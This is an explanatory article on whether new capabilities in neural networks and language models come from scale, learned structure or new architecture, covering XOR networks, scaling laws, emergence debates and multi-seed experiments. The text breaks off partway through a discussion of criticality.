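# Does new functionality require new structure? Design, evolution and scale as sources of capability

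## What counts as a function, a structure and emergence

The function of a technological system is what it can reliably do, and its structure is the arrangement of its parts and the connections between them. A system may gain an ability because its parts are rearranged, because more parts of the same kind are added, or because an old arrangement is put to a new use. Researchers disagree about which of these changes produces new capabilities. The question arises for logic circuits, and for computer programs and electronic hardware evolved by mutation and selection. The debate is most active in machine learning, where developers who want a more capable model have to decide whether to enlarge an existing design or invent a new one.

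An observer can judge function from behaviour alone. In AI models, function is usually called capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on moving abilities from one model to another, counts a model as having a capability only if its average score over many similar questions and phrasings stays well above a baseline and small changes of wording don't bring it down. The paper also separates latent capabilities, which a better prompt or a small adjustment to the model's internal signals can bring out, from absent ones, which only further training can supply. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because, as an explainer from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out, a test can generally show that a capability is present but not that it is absent. A test may therefore first detect an ability long after the structure behind it formed.

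### A worked example: exclusive or

The exclusive-or (XOR) function takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. A staircase light with a switch at each end works this way.

Suppose the only available part is a threshold unit, the simplest kind of artificial neuron. The unit multiplies each input by a number (a weight), adds up the results, adds one more number (the bias), and outputs 1 if the total is above zero:

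y = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0, and y = 0 otherwise.

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2024) gives weights and biases with which one such unit computes AND (both weights 1, bias −1) and OR (both weights 1, bias 0). For XOR, the weights would have to meet four conditions at once.

| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | Condition on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
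| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, which is the same as w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. The top row requires −b to be at least zero, so w₁ + w₂ + b must be above zero, which contradicts the bottom row. Therefore, no weights satisfy all four conditions. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published the proof in 1969. Geometrically, a threshold unit draws a straight line across the plane of inputs, and no straight line puts (0,1) and (1,0) on one side and (0,0) and (1,1) on the other.

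Training cannot remove this limit. In *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of an online course on neural networks, a single unit trained with the classical learning rule still makes four errors per pass after going through the four cases 100 times. But the limit is quite narrow. According to the same chapter, there are sixteen possible functions of two binary inputs, and one unit can compute fourteen of them, all but XOR and its opposite.

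Two more units remove the obstacle. They form a hidden layer, which sits between the inputs and the output unit. With the weights from *The XOR Problem*:

- h₁ = 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 > 0, which is OR
- h₂ = 1 if −x₁ − x₂ + 1.5 > 0, which is NAND, or "not both"
- y = 1 if h₁ + h₂ − 1.5 > 0, which is AND

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
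| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The hidden layer maps the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) to the same pair, (1,1). This discards which input was on, a fact that does not affect the answer, and leaves three points that a straight line can separate.

Other weights work too. Jurafsky and Martin print a solution with units that output the total when it is positive and 0 when it is not. In their solution, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and y = h₁ − 2h₂. We can therefore know that a system computes XOR and still know little about how it does so.

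### Three levels of structure

The structure that computes XOR includes the right weights as well as the hidden layer. With random weights, the same wiring will usually compute something else. In the example a person worked out the weights by hand, which is feasible only because the target function is tiny and fully known. According to *Breaking Through*, another chapter of the online course, nobody in 1969 had a broadly effective way to find such weights automatically. The standard method today is backpropagation, which calculates how the error would change with each weight and then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

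"New structure" can thus mean at least two things. It can mean a new architecture, which is the wiring that people fix before training, such as the number and type of layers. It can also mean new learned structure, which is the organisation that training creates in the weights. If a network can compute XOR only after training, it has gained learned structure without changing its architecture.

Size matters to this as well, in a way that is easy to miss. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (2024) treats a noisy version of XOR in which the data form clouds of points instead of four exact cases. Four hidden units are the fewest that can solve the task optimally, but from some random starting weights training never gets there, because the units do not cover all four quadrants of the plane. With ten units a good start is more likely. If each unit's starting direction is equally likely to fall in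 any quadrant, four units cover all of them about 9% of the time and ten units about 78% of the time. The extra units add nothing that the task requires. They make it more probable that training will find an arrangement that a smaller network could also have held. (Researchers fix the random choices of a run with a number called the seed, so two seeds give two otherwise identical runs, and one may succeed where the other fails.)

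Structure can also sit in a third place, the system surrounding the network, and XOR illustrates this too. Suppose a small program runs a single NAND unit with frozen weights four times and stores the results. The program first feeds in x₁ and x₂ and stores the answer as n. It then feeds in x₁ with n, then x₂ with n, and finally the answers from those two runs. The last output is XOR: for inputs 0 and 1 the four answers are 1, 1, 0, 1, and for inputs 1 and 1 they are 0, 1, 1, 0. The program adds a loop and scratch memory, but the unit's weights are unchanged and there is no added hidden layer.

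For today's AI models, the surrounding system includes the prompt (the text a user or developer supplies), the reasoning the model writes out before answering, stored memory, and tools such as a search engine or a calculator. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a newer draft of their textbook, describe how a few worked examples in a prompt can lead a model to perform a new task without changing any of its weights. The effect ends with the conversation. The claim that a new ability "needed no new structure" may therefore be true of the architecture but not the weights, or true of both but not the surrounding system.

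Systems also differ in where their structure came from. In a designed system, someone who intended the function chose the parts and connections, which is why, as CSET observes, people can more or less explain a car by studying its components. In an evolved system, variation and selection on performance built up the structure without anyone needing to understand it. A trained network is a mixture: people design the architecture, the weights start as random numbers, and an automatic procedure adjusts them. Because these labels describe a system's history, the same finished network could be either designed or trained. Backpropagation could in principle arrive at the same weights that a person wrote down for XOR.

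### Networks, training and scaling laws

A modern neural network connects many units like those above, usually with a smoother rule than the all-or-nothing threshold. Its parameters are its weights and biases. The XOR network has nine parameters. Jurafsky and Martin say large language models have from under a billion to many trillions.

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training loss measures how badly the model predicts the text, so lower is better. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, and training averages this over a very large number of positions. In one of the textbook's examples, a model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08 after "So long and thanks for". The loss at that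 position is about 0.82 if the next word is "all" and about 2.5 if it is "that".

Nearly all large language models use an architecture called the transformer. It consists of a stack of similar blocks, from 12 to 96 or more according to Jurafsky and Martin (2025), and each block updates a list of numbers that represents each token. Part of every block is a set of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For a token i and an earlier token j, a head computes a score

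score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d,

where qᵢ (the query) and kⱼ (the key) are lists of d numbers that the head calculates from the two tokens with weights of its own. The head then converts the scores into positive fractions that sum to 1, and uses these fractions to take a weighted average of further information from the tokens. The fractions make up the head's attention pattern. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", a head working on "it" may put most of its attention on "chicken" and "road", since the pronoun could refer to either.

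Attention heads show the difference between designed architecture and learned structure. The designers of the original transformer gave each layer eight heads, but training determined what each head attended to. Jurafsky and Martin cite 2020 work in which Christopher Manning and colleagues found heads that attend from a verb's direct object back to the verb, a grammatical relation that nobody had programmed into the model.

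A model is first pretrained to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and most of its knowledge comes from this stage. Developers then train it to follow instructions and to produce answers that people prefer. They also use reinforcement learning, often on mathematics and other problems with checkable answers, to adjust the weights so that successful attempts become more likely. All these stages change the weights, but none needs to change the architecture.

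Scale, in this debate, means the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the computation that training consumes. A scaling law relates scale to loss. A common form is

L(C) = L₀ + a·C^(−α).

Here C is the computation used in training and L(C) is the resulting loss, normally on text that the model has not seen. L₀ is the floor that the loss approaches as C grows. The positive constants a and α come from fitting the curve to measurements, where a sets the size of the reducible part of the loss and α sets how fast that part shrinks. If α were 0.05, each tenfold increase in computation would cut the remaining reducible loss by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is roughly 0.89. The curve applies only if developers use the computation sensibly. Jurafsky and Martin cite a 2022 result by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues that parameters and training tokens should each grow roughly with the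 square root of C, so a hundredfold increase in computation calls for about ten times as many of both.

The formula predicts how well a model will guess the next token on average. It contains no term for any particular task, so it can't be used to predict whether the model will be able to add.

### Two meanings of emergence

Much of the dispute about new capabilities comes from two meanings of the word "emergence". The older meaning belongs to the study of complex systems, and its best-known statement is the physicist Philip Anderson's essay *More Is Different* (1972). Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but he denied that someone who knows those laws can reconstruct the world from them. He argued that large collections of particles show new properties at each level of complexity, and that understanding these properties takes research as fundamental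 as any other.

Anderson's main example was a series of molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogens at the base, and the nitrogen slips through to the other side and back some 30 billion times a second. In a truly steady state the molecule therefore has no preferred side, as the symmetry of the underlying laws requires. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and flips at a tenth of the rate. Nobody had observed phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, flipping at a measurable rate. Sugar molecules from living things, with about 40 atoms, all spiral the same way and never flip. The same laws apply to all these molecules, but past a certain size, physicists predict what a molecule does by treating its lopsided shape as fixed. They call this broken symmetry. In a later retrospective (American Institute of Physics, 1991), Anderson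 described it as a large collection of simple objects losing the symmetry of the forces that govern it. He did not think such things were easy to foresee, since physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before they managed it.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) apply this tradition to AI in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. They define emergence as, at a minimum, a reorganisation of a system that makes it possible to predict its behaviour from a new and usually shorter description. The reorganisation need not be sudden. The shorter description comes from coarse-graining, which means replacing many detailed variables with a few summary ones. For example, an engineer can describe water by bulk properties, such as total mass and pressure, without tracking the position of each molecule.

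The machine-learning meaning dates from 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The standard example is three-digit addition, for which Krakauer and colleagues quote accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The definition describes how test scores change with model size and, as *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) notes, does not specify the mechanism inside the model.

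Emergence in either sense can occur without the other. A network might reorganise internally while its scores rise gradually, or its scores might jump without any internal reorganisation. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), concludes that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense. It adds that most of the 137 abilities in Wei's catalogue remain untested against this stricter standard. The confusion can be traced to how Wei's group defined emergence. CSET notes that they drew on a definition by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who was inspired by Anderson's essay. Their definition kept the idea that quantity turns into quality but mostly dropped the need for a new description.

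XOR is an awkward case for these definitions of emergence. A three-unit network can compute it and a one-unit network can't, which resembles the machine-learning definition, except that anyone who has read the proof can predict the difference. The larger network also has a good short description, "OR and NAND, joined by AND", which replaces nine numbers and stays true if any of them changes slightly. Yet few people would call the network emergent, because a person designed it. Krakauer and colleagues concede this difficulty, writing that all engineered systems have to screen off irrelevant detail but that people rarely call them emergent, since someone was aiming at the result.

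Complexity science has no settled test for emergence either. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) lists several mathematical criteria now in use and notes that they can rank the same system differently. CSET uses the term more loosely, describing every ability that a neural network attains as emergent because nobody specifies any of them by hand. That is a fair use of the word, but it excludes no ability, so it cannot help determine what produces a new capability.

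### Four views

On the scale view, more parameters, data and computation are enough to bring new capabilities, and the architecture can stay broadly as it is.

On the reorganisation view, a new ability counts as emergent only if the network has reorganised internally in a way that allows a shorter description. Krakauer and colleagues defend this view with a list of five conditions.

On the new-architecture view, people will have to invent new designs for some capabilities, because present designs will not produce them at any practical size.

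On the reuse view, a new capability can appear without new structure, because structure that arose for one function can take on another, which biologists call exaptation.

Growth may cause a network's interior to reorganise, as it does in Anderson's molecules, so the scale view and the reorganisation view can both be true of the same network. But the scale view is incompatible with the new-architecture view when both are applied to the same capability.

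## The view that scale alone brings new capabilities

The case for scale began as an interpretation of the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. The program that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to write an understanding of chess into their programs. Search also succeeded in Go some 20 years later, combined with learning from self-play. In the 1970s, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition contest in which statistical models that did a great deal of computation beat programs containing hand-written knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

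Sutton's explanation is largely economic. The cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, but researchers plan as if the amount available to them were fixed. Built-in knowledge helps over the span of a typical project, but the gains later level off. It can even hinder progress, because it complicates a method and makes it less able to use more computation. In Sutton's view, search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation becomes available.

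In his essay, Sutton does not quite claim that scale is enough. His examples are all fields where the pattern held, and he does not look for exceptions. The winning networks in his account of computer vision still use convolution, a human-designed structure that applies the same small filter at every position of an image. He argues against building in knowledge of the world, but leaves open how much of the learning machinery people still have to invent.

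### From smooth loss to sudden skills

A year later, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gave the idea a formula for one architecture, the transformer. The power law described earlier holds there whether parameters, data or computation is the limiting factor. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) write that this let developers such as their own employer, Anthropic, estimate the loss a model would reach on a given budget, which made building a larger model much less risky. However, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, the slope differs between experimental regimes, so the law is a local empirical model and not a universal theorem.

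Individual skills did not improve as smoothly. The three-digit addition scores quoted earlier, which rise from 1% to 80%, come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. The prompts in that test included a few worked sums. Ganguli and colleagues found a similar pattern in the scores of DeepMind's Gopher models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The models with fewer than 6 billion parameters all scored below 30% (guessing gives 25%), while the largest, with 280 billion, scored 60%.

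*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases, using the definition given earlier, and made "emergent abilities" a standard term. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, counts more than 5,500 citations of the paper within four years. The table below shows some of the scales at which the abilities appeared. Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

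| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (26 topics) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (30 topics) | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
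| Gain from writing out steps in eight-digit addition, after extra training | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

The best argument for scale in the collection comes from Word in Context, a test in which a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at its largest size. Its developers suspected the architecture, which reads text only from left to right, or the training objective, and suggested training a model of comparable size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the left-to-right design and was also near chance at 62 billion parameters, but it scored clearly above chance at 540 billion. The test therefore did not require a new architecture, though that would have been a reasonable conclusion in 2020. Architecture may still have made a difference, because PaLM used about eight times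 as much training computation as GPT-3, and a model that reads in both directions might have needed much less.

Wei and colleagues offer few explanations for the thresholds. They suggest that the number of layers a task requires might grow at least in proportion to its number of sequential steps, and that a task requiring world knowledge might need enough parameters to store it. Both suggestions concern the model's structure. Developers usually enlarge a transformer by adding layers as well as widening them, so a larger model with the same architecture can also perform a longer chain of operations.

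### The quantization model

If skills arrive suddenly, why does the loss fall so smoothly? Ganguli and colleagues compare the situation to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a particular day. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this intuition into mathematics. They assume that predicting text breaks down into a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or not. Some quanta are useful more often than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. Finally, the frequencies with which the quanta are useful follow a power law. The k-th most common quantum helps with a fraction of predictions

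pₖ = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1),

where α is a positive number and the constant ζ(α+1) makes the fractions add up to 1.

Suppose each prediction depends on one quantum, and the loss on that prediction is b before the network learns the quantum and a afterwards. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of

Lₙ = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …) ≈ a + constant · n^(−α).

The sum in brackets covers the quanta that the network still lacks, and it shrinks as a power of n. This gives the smooth curve of the scaling laws, even though the network learns each quantum all at once, because each new quantum removes only about α/n of the remaining reducible loss. With α = 0.4 and 100 quanta in place, the next one removes about 0.4%. Nobody would notice that on a loss curve, but someone testing that particular skill would see it go from absent to present.

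The model also relates the reducible loss to the amount of parameters and data. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, then n is proportional to the network's size N, and the reducible loss falls as N^(−α). If a network needs to see a minimum number of examples of each quantum, the exponent for data is smaller, at α/(α+1). With α = 0.4, ten times as many parameters would cut the reducible loss by 60%, and ten times as much data would cut it by 48%.

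Michaud and colleagues first tested this on a task in which they knew what the quanta were. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise, so the parity of two bits is XOR. They made 500 subtasks. In each, the network had to compute the parity of a particular three bits out of 100, and additional bits indicated which subtask applied. Some subtasks were much more common in the data than others, following the power law with α = 0.4. They then trained networks with a single hidden layer of between 10 and 500 units. Each subtask had a rough size below which networks failed and above which they succeeded, and networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The average loss over all 500 subtasks followed a smooth power law.

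The results for language were less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models, a family of transformers that differ in size, on about 10 million tokens of text. The average loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083 over the first six models, but the seventh and largest did not fit. For some tokens, which they call monogenic, the loss dropped at one particular size. For most, it improved at several sizes, which they interpret to mean that those predictions draw on several quanta. They call these tokens polygenic, and both terms come from genetics. However, almost any gradual curve could be described as polygenic, and they admit that it might be simpler to treat scaling as smooth throughout. They also say that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one training run at each size.

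They looked for the quanta more directly by grouping tokens for which the same changes to the weights would reduce the loss. In the smallest Pythia model, many of the groups made sense as skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. When they ranked the groups by size, the sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24, while the theory implies −1.08. The measurement has an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but is not a strict test of it.

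Later work has kept the idea of discrete skills but questioned the details. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. It proposes a "domino" version that makes the two exponents equal. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the composite tasks that use them, whereas Michaud and colleagues had treated their quanta as independent. It also cites a 2026 analysis by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs hidden in the average.

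The definition of a quantum matters more to the question of structure than the exponents do. Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as an indivisible computational module. On their account, a network that gains a skill does gain new structure, but it learns that structure, and the architecture only has to provide room for it. This is probably the most defensible form of the scale view. In this form, "scale is enough" means that people don't have to design new structure for each skill, though the network still has to learn it.

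### The metric objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), questioned whether there were any jumps to explain, mainly on arithmetical grounds. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent. The model passes an exact-match test only if all ten tokens are right, which happens with probability p¹⁰, while its loss per token is −ln p.

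| Probability that a token is right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

The first three columns improve steadily down the table. In the last column, a model seems to have no ability at first and then gains most of its ability between 0.80 and 0.95. A small test makes this effect worse. A model with a true score of 0.1% would get every question wrong on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, and so would appear unable to do the task.

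The same reasoning makes the improvement in three-digit addition look much less dramatic. If we treat each sum as four digits that the model gets right independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting about 32%, 53% and 95% of the digits right, so an eightyfold improvement becomes a threefold one. This conversion is only rough, because real errors are not independent and GPT-3's tokens do not line up with single digits.

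Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same outputs by the number of tokens that would have to change to make the answer right, performance improved smoothly with size. When they enlarged the test, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that was the source of many of the claimed emergent abilities. More than 92% of those abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives credit only if the right option is the model's top choice. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when the researchers replaced the multiple-choice score with the Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities. They also created jumps deliberately in small image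 networks whose reconstruction error fell smoothly with size. The networks appeared to gain the ability to reconstruct images suddenly when the researchers counted a reconstruction as successful only if its error was below a chosen cutoff.

The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because two very common metrics would account for most examples of any kind of result. The re-scoring experiments are stronger evidence, since they change only how the same outputs are scored. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They noted that exact match could hide gradual gains, and that on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks the loss improved even among small models whose scores were near chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which do not require long answers. Schaeffer's group replied that multiple-choice scoring also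 has a threshold.

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that there was no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts. The paper makes a narrower claim, that some previously reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and leaves open whether language models can have such abilities. A smooth curve is also weak evidence about structure, because the probability of a correct digit could rise from 0.5 to 0.95 as one mechanism slowly improved or as a better one gradually took over. Exact match is not an arbitrary metric either, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. If a capability is something a system can do reliably, then a model with 90% accuracy has one that a model with 11% accuracy lacks, even if the probability per token rose gradually between them.

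Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored partly trained models on MMLU and a similar benchmark, C-Eval, using the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer. Both measures began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. This links the turning point to loss, which either more data or more parameters can lower.

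### Many runs at each size

Nearly all of these curves have the same weakness, which is that each point comes from a single training run. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers hundreds of times at each size, changing only the seed. In one task, with 250 seeds, a model received two numbers and had to count from the first to the second. It practised on sequences of up to 30 numbers and then faced sequences of 60. In the other, with 200 seeds, it learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. (The models wrote these sums in reverse order, with hints marking the positions of the digits, because this is known to help transformers handle longer numbers.)

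At many sizes, some models handled the longer problems well, others mostly failed, and few fell in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, and so did their average score, but the most common result jumped. If 40% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, the most likely outcome for a researcher who trains one model at each size is a failure followed by a success. The researcher may then conclude that the larger size made the ability possible. Zhao and colleagues could produce either a sudden jump or a nearly straight curve from the same task and training data by picking particular seeds.

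They then checked whether the clusters were an artefact of exact-match scoring. Instead of marking each answer right or wrong, they recorded the loss on its worst token, a measure that changes continuously as the model improves. The two clusters remained.

The experiments also revealed a different kind of threshold, a minimum size below which no run succeeded. On the addition task, successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, although most runs still failed at that size. Zhao and colleagues take this to be the minimum capacity for the task. On the counting task, one-layer models were nearly perfect at the lengths seen in training but always failed on longer sequences, however many parameters extra width added. With the depth fixed at four layers, wider models even succeeded less often over part of the range, although the ones that did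 succeed kept getting better.

Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would be too expensive, so for a more realistic test Zhao and colleagues started with finished models from the Qwen2.5 family. They replaced the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer with random values, then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10%, the copies split into one cluster near zero and another at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20% MMLU questions, every copy reached about the guessing level. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did so consistently with only 10%. The split also appeared in the loss on the answers, and a statistical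 test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). The loss on the training text formed only one smooth cluster.

These scores are low, and the clusters differed mainly in whether a model had relearned to give a valid answer, not in how much history or law it knew. The partial reset is also only a stand-in for training from scratch. An experiment on English grammar avoids both problems, though with much smaller models. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules equally well: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main one. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only moving the main auxiliary gives a grammatical question. With three layers, most models mastered neither rule and scored around 70% on sentences where the rules give different questions. With six layers, most of the 80 models scored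 100% and some scored 0%. The extra layers allowed a model to follow a rule consistently, but the seed still influenced which rule it learned.

The results partly support both sides. Those who believe in emergence are right that a given model tends either to have one of these abilities or to lack it, and that this is not just a product of the scoring. The abilities also require a minimum model size, but the size at which a single run jumps depends partly on luck and can be well above that minimum. The sceptics are right that there is a smooth underlying change, but it is in the chance of success rather than the skill of each model. Scale helps partly by making a training run more likely to succeed, as extra hidden units do in the noisy XOR task.

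### What changes along with size

Model families seldom differ in size alone. Gopher and Chinchilla, for example, used about the same amount of training computation, but Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and so was trained on roughly four times as much text. It passed the MMLU threshold with 70 billion parameters, while Gopher needed 280 billion. Wei and colleagues say that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better data may lower it.

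The content of the training data matters as much as the quantity. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, raising the share of MMLU questions above 20% had roughly the same effect on the smaller model as tripling its size when the share was 10%. The quantization model implies something similar, since skills that are more common in the training text are learned earlier. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses that model to explain why extra parameters help less when data are scarce. Repeating the same text does not supply examples of rare skills missing from it, so a larger network has room for skills it cannot learn.

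Training after the pretraining stage can move a threshold by even more. Wei and colleagues report that training on tasks phrased as instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only at around 100 billion. Another group soon obtained the same ability in smaller models with a different architecture. The last row of the table of thresholds shows a larger gap. LaMDA models given extra training in writing out intermediate steps began to benefit on eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters, whereas GPT-3, without such training, needed 13 billion to begin doing three-digit sums. The comparison is loose because the two families differ in many ways, but with a gap of more than 300 times, it is hard to see how size alone could set the threshold.

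Results also depend on the recipe, the many settings that people choose before a run, such as the size of each training step. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried to fit a scaling law to transformers with 4 to 34 million parameters. With 4 combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64 it was clearly visible, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings. The share of combinations that came close to the best achievable loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. Some of the apparent benefit of size may therefore come from needing less careful tuning. The study also found limits to extrapolating from small experiments. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to different samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further from it, because the estimates of the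 final loss floor varied widely.

Even a good forecast of loss is not enough to forecast abilities. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models of different sizes and architectures have equal capabilities when their loss is equal, but only if they were trained on the same data. They also report, from their own earlier work, that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) similarly concludes that pretraining loss alone does not consistently predict gains on particular chemistry tasks. The choice of metric still matters too. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), accuracy on individual tasks varied considerably between stages of training, while a continuous measure of how well the model predicted the answer text gave smoother trends.

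Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, had more success by measuring partial progress. They give a model an expert's written solution and record how well the model predicts each token. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still predict the crucial steps in a written solution. They used each method to rank 18 reasoning models, with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters, and compared these rankings with the models' actual ranking on difficult mathematics, science and programming tests. The correlation (1 means perfect agreement) was 0.36 for loss on general web text and 0.81 for a combination of their measures on held-out tests. The poor result for loss does not contradict Lourie and colleagues, since these models came from six families and had gone through different kinds of later training. Within a single training run,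 the measures also predicted accuracy after 18 times as much computation, with about half the error of existing methods.

Results like these make it harder to maintain that new abilities are unpredictable in principle, as the 2022 definition of emergence implied. But the method requires an expert's worked solution to the task. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that a language model accepts any input, so some of its abilities stay unknown until somebody asks for them, and no one can prepare such a solution for a task nobody has thought of.

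## The view that emergence means a reorganised interior

Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word "emergence" for cases where a network succeeds at a task and has also formed new coarse-grained variables that explain its success. They consider the argument over whether test scores jump largely irrelevant. They think familiar words such as learning, inference and compression adequately describe most of what people call emergent in language models.

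Their standard example is a fluid. The equations of fluid dynamics predict its flow from a few bulk quantities alone. Physicists call such a higher-level account an effective theory. It "screens off" the lower level, which means that someone who already knows the bulk quantities would gain almost nothing by learning where each molecule is. Effective theories let people work with far less information (engineers can build a bridge without quantum mechanics), and for Krakauer and colleagues this is why emergence matters.

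In a language model, the weights and the outputs of individual units correspond to the molecules. To show that three-digit addition had emerged, a researcher would need to find a few internal variables, perhaps one for each digit and one for the carry, and show that they predict the model's answers without reference to particular weights. Krakauer and colleagues criticised the survey by Berti and colleagues for overlooking effective theories, and Berti and colleagues adopted their standard in a later version. They ask whether a small circuit tracks the ability, whether interfering with that circuit changes the behaviour, and whether a description of the circuit makes the weights unnecessary.

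### Five conditions

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold.

The first is scaling, in which adding more parts of a generic kind has to produce a new organisation with a short description. Anderson's molecules do this, since small ones flip constantly while larger ones hold a fixed, lopsided shape. One sign of such a change is a scaling law whose exponent differs above a certain size. An unusual curve is not enough evidence by itself. Some researchers have proposed double descent, in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows, as a case of emergence, but ordinary linear regression can produce the same curve. Krakauer and colleagues find more persuasive evidence in one network where the peak of the curve coincided with a change in the statistical pattern of the weights.

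A system shows criticality when it changes rapidly or discontinuously as a control variable passes some value, and the new phase needs a new description. Iron, for example, loses its magnetism when heated past a certain temperature. A language model's jump in accuracy looks similar on a graph, but temperature is a single quantity, whereas "scale" stands for billions of interdependent parameters, a vast body of interdependent text, or both. *From Approximation to Emergence* accepts that some jumps reflect real transitions but says the field still has to find the critical variable.

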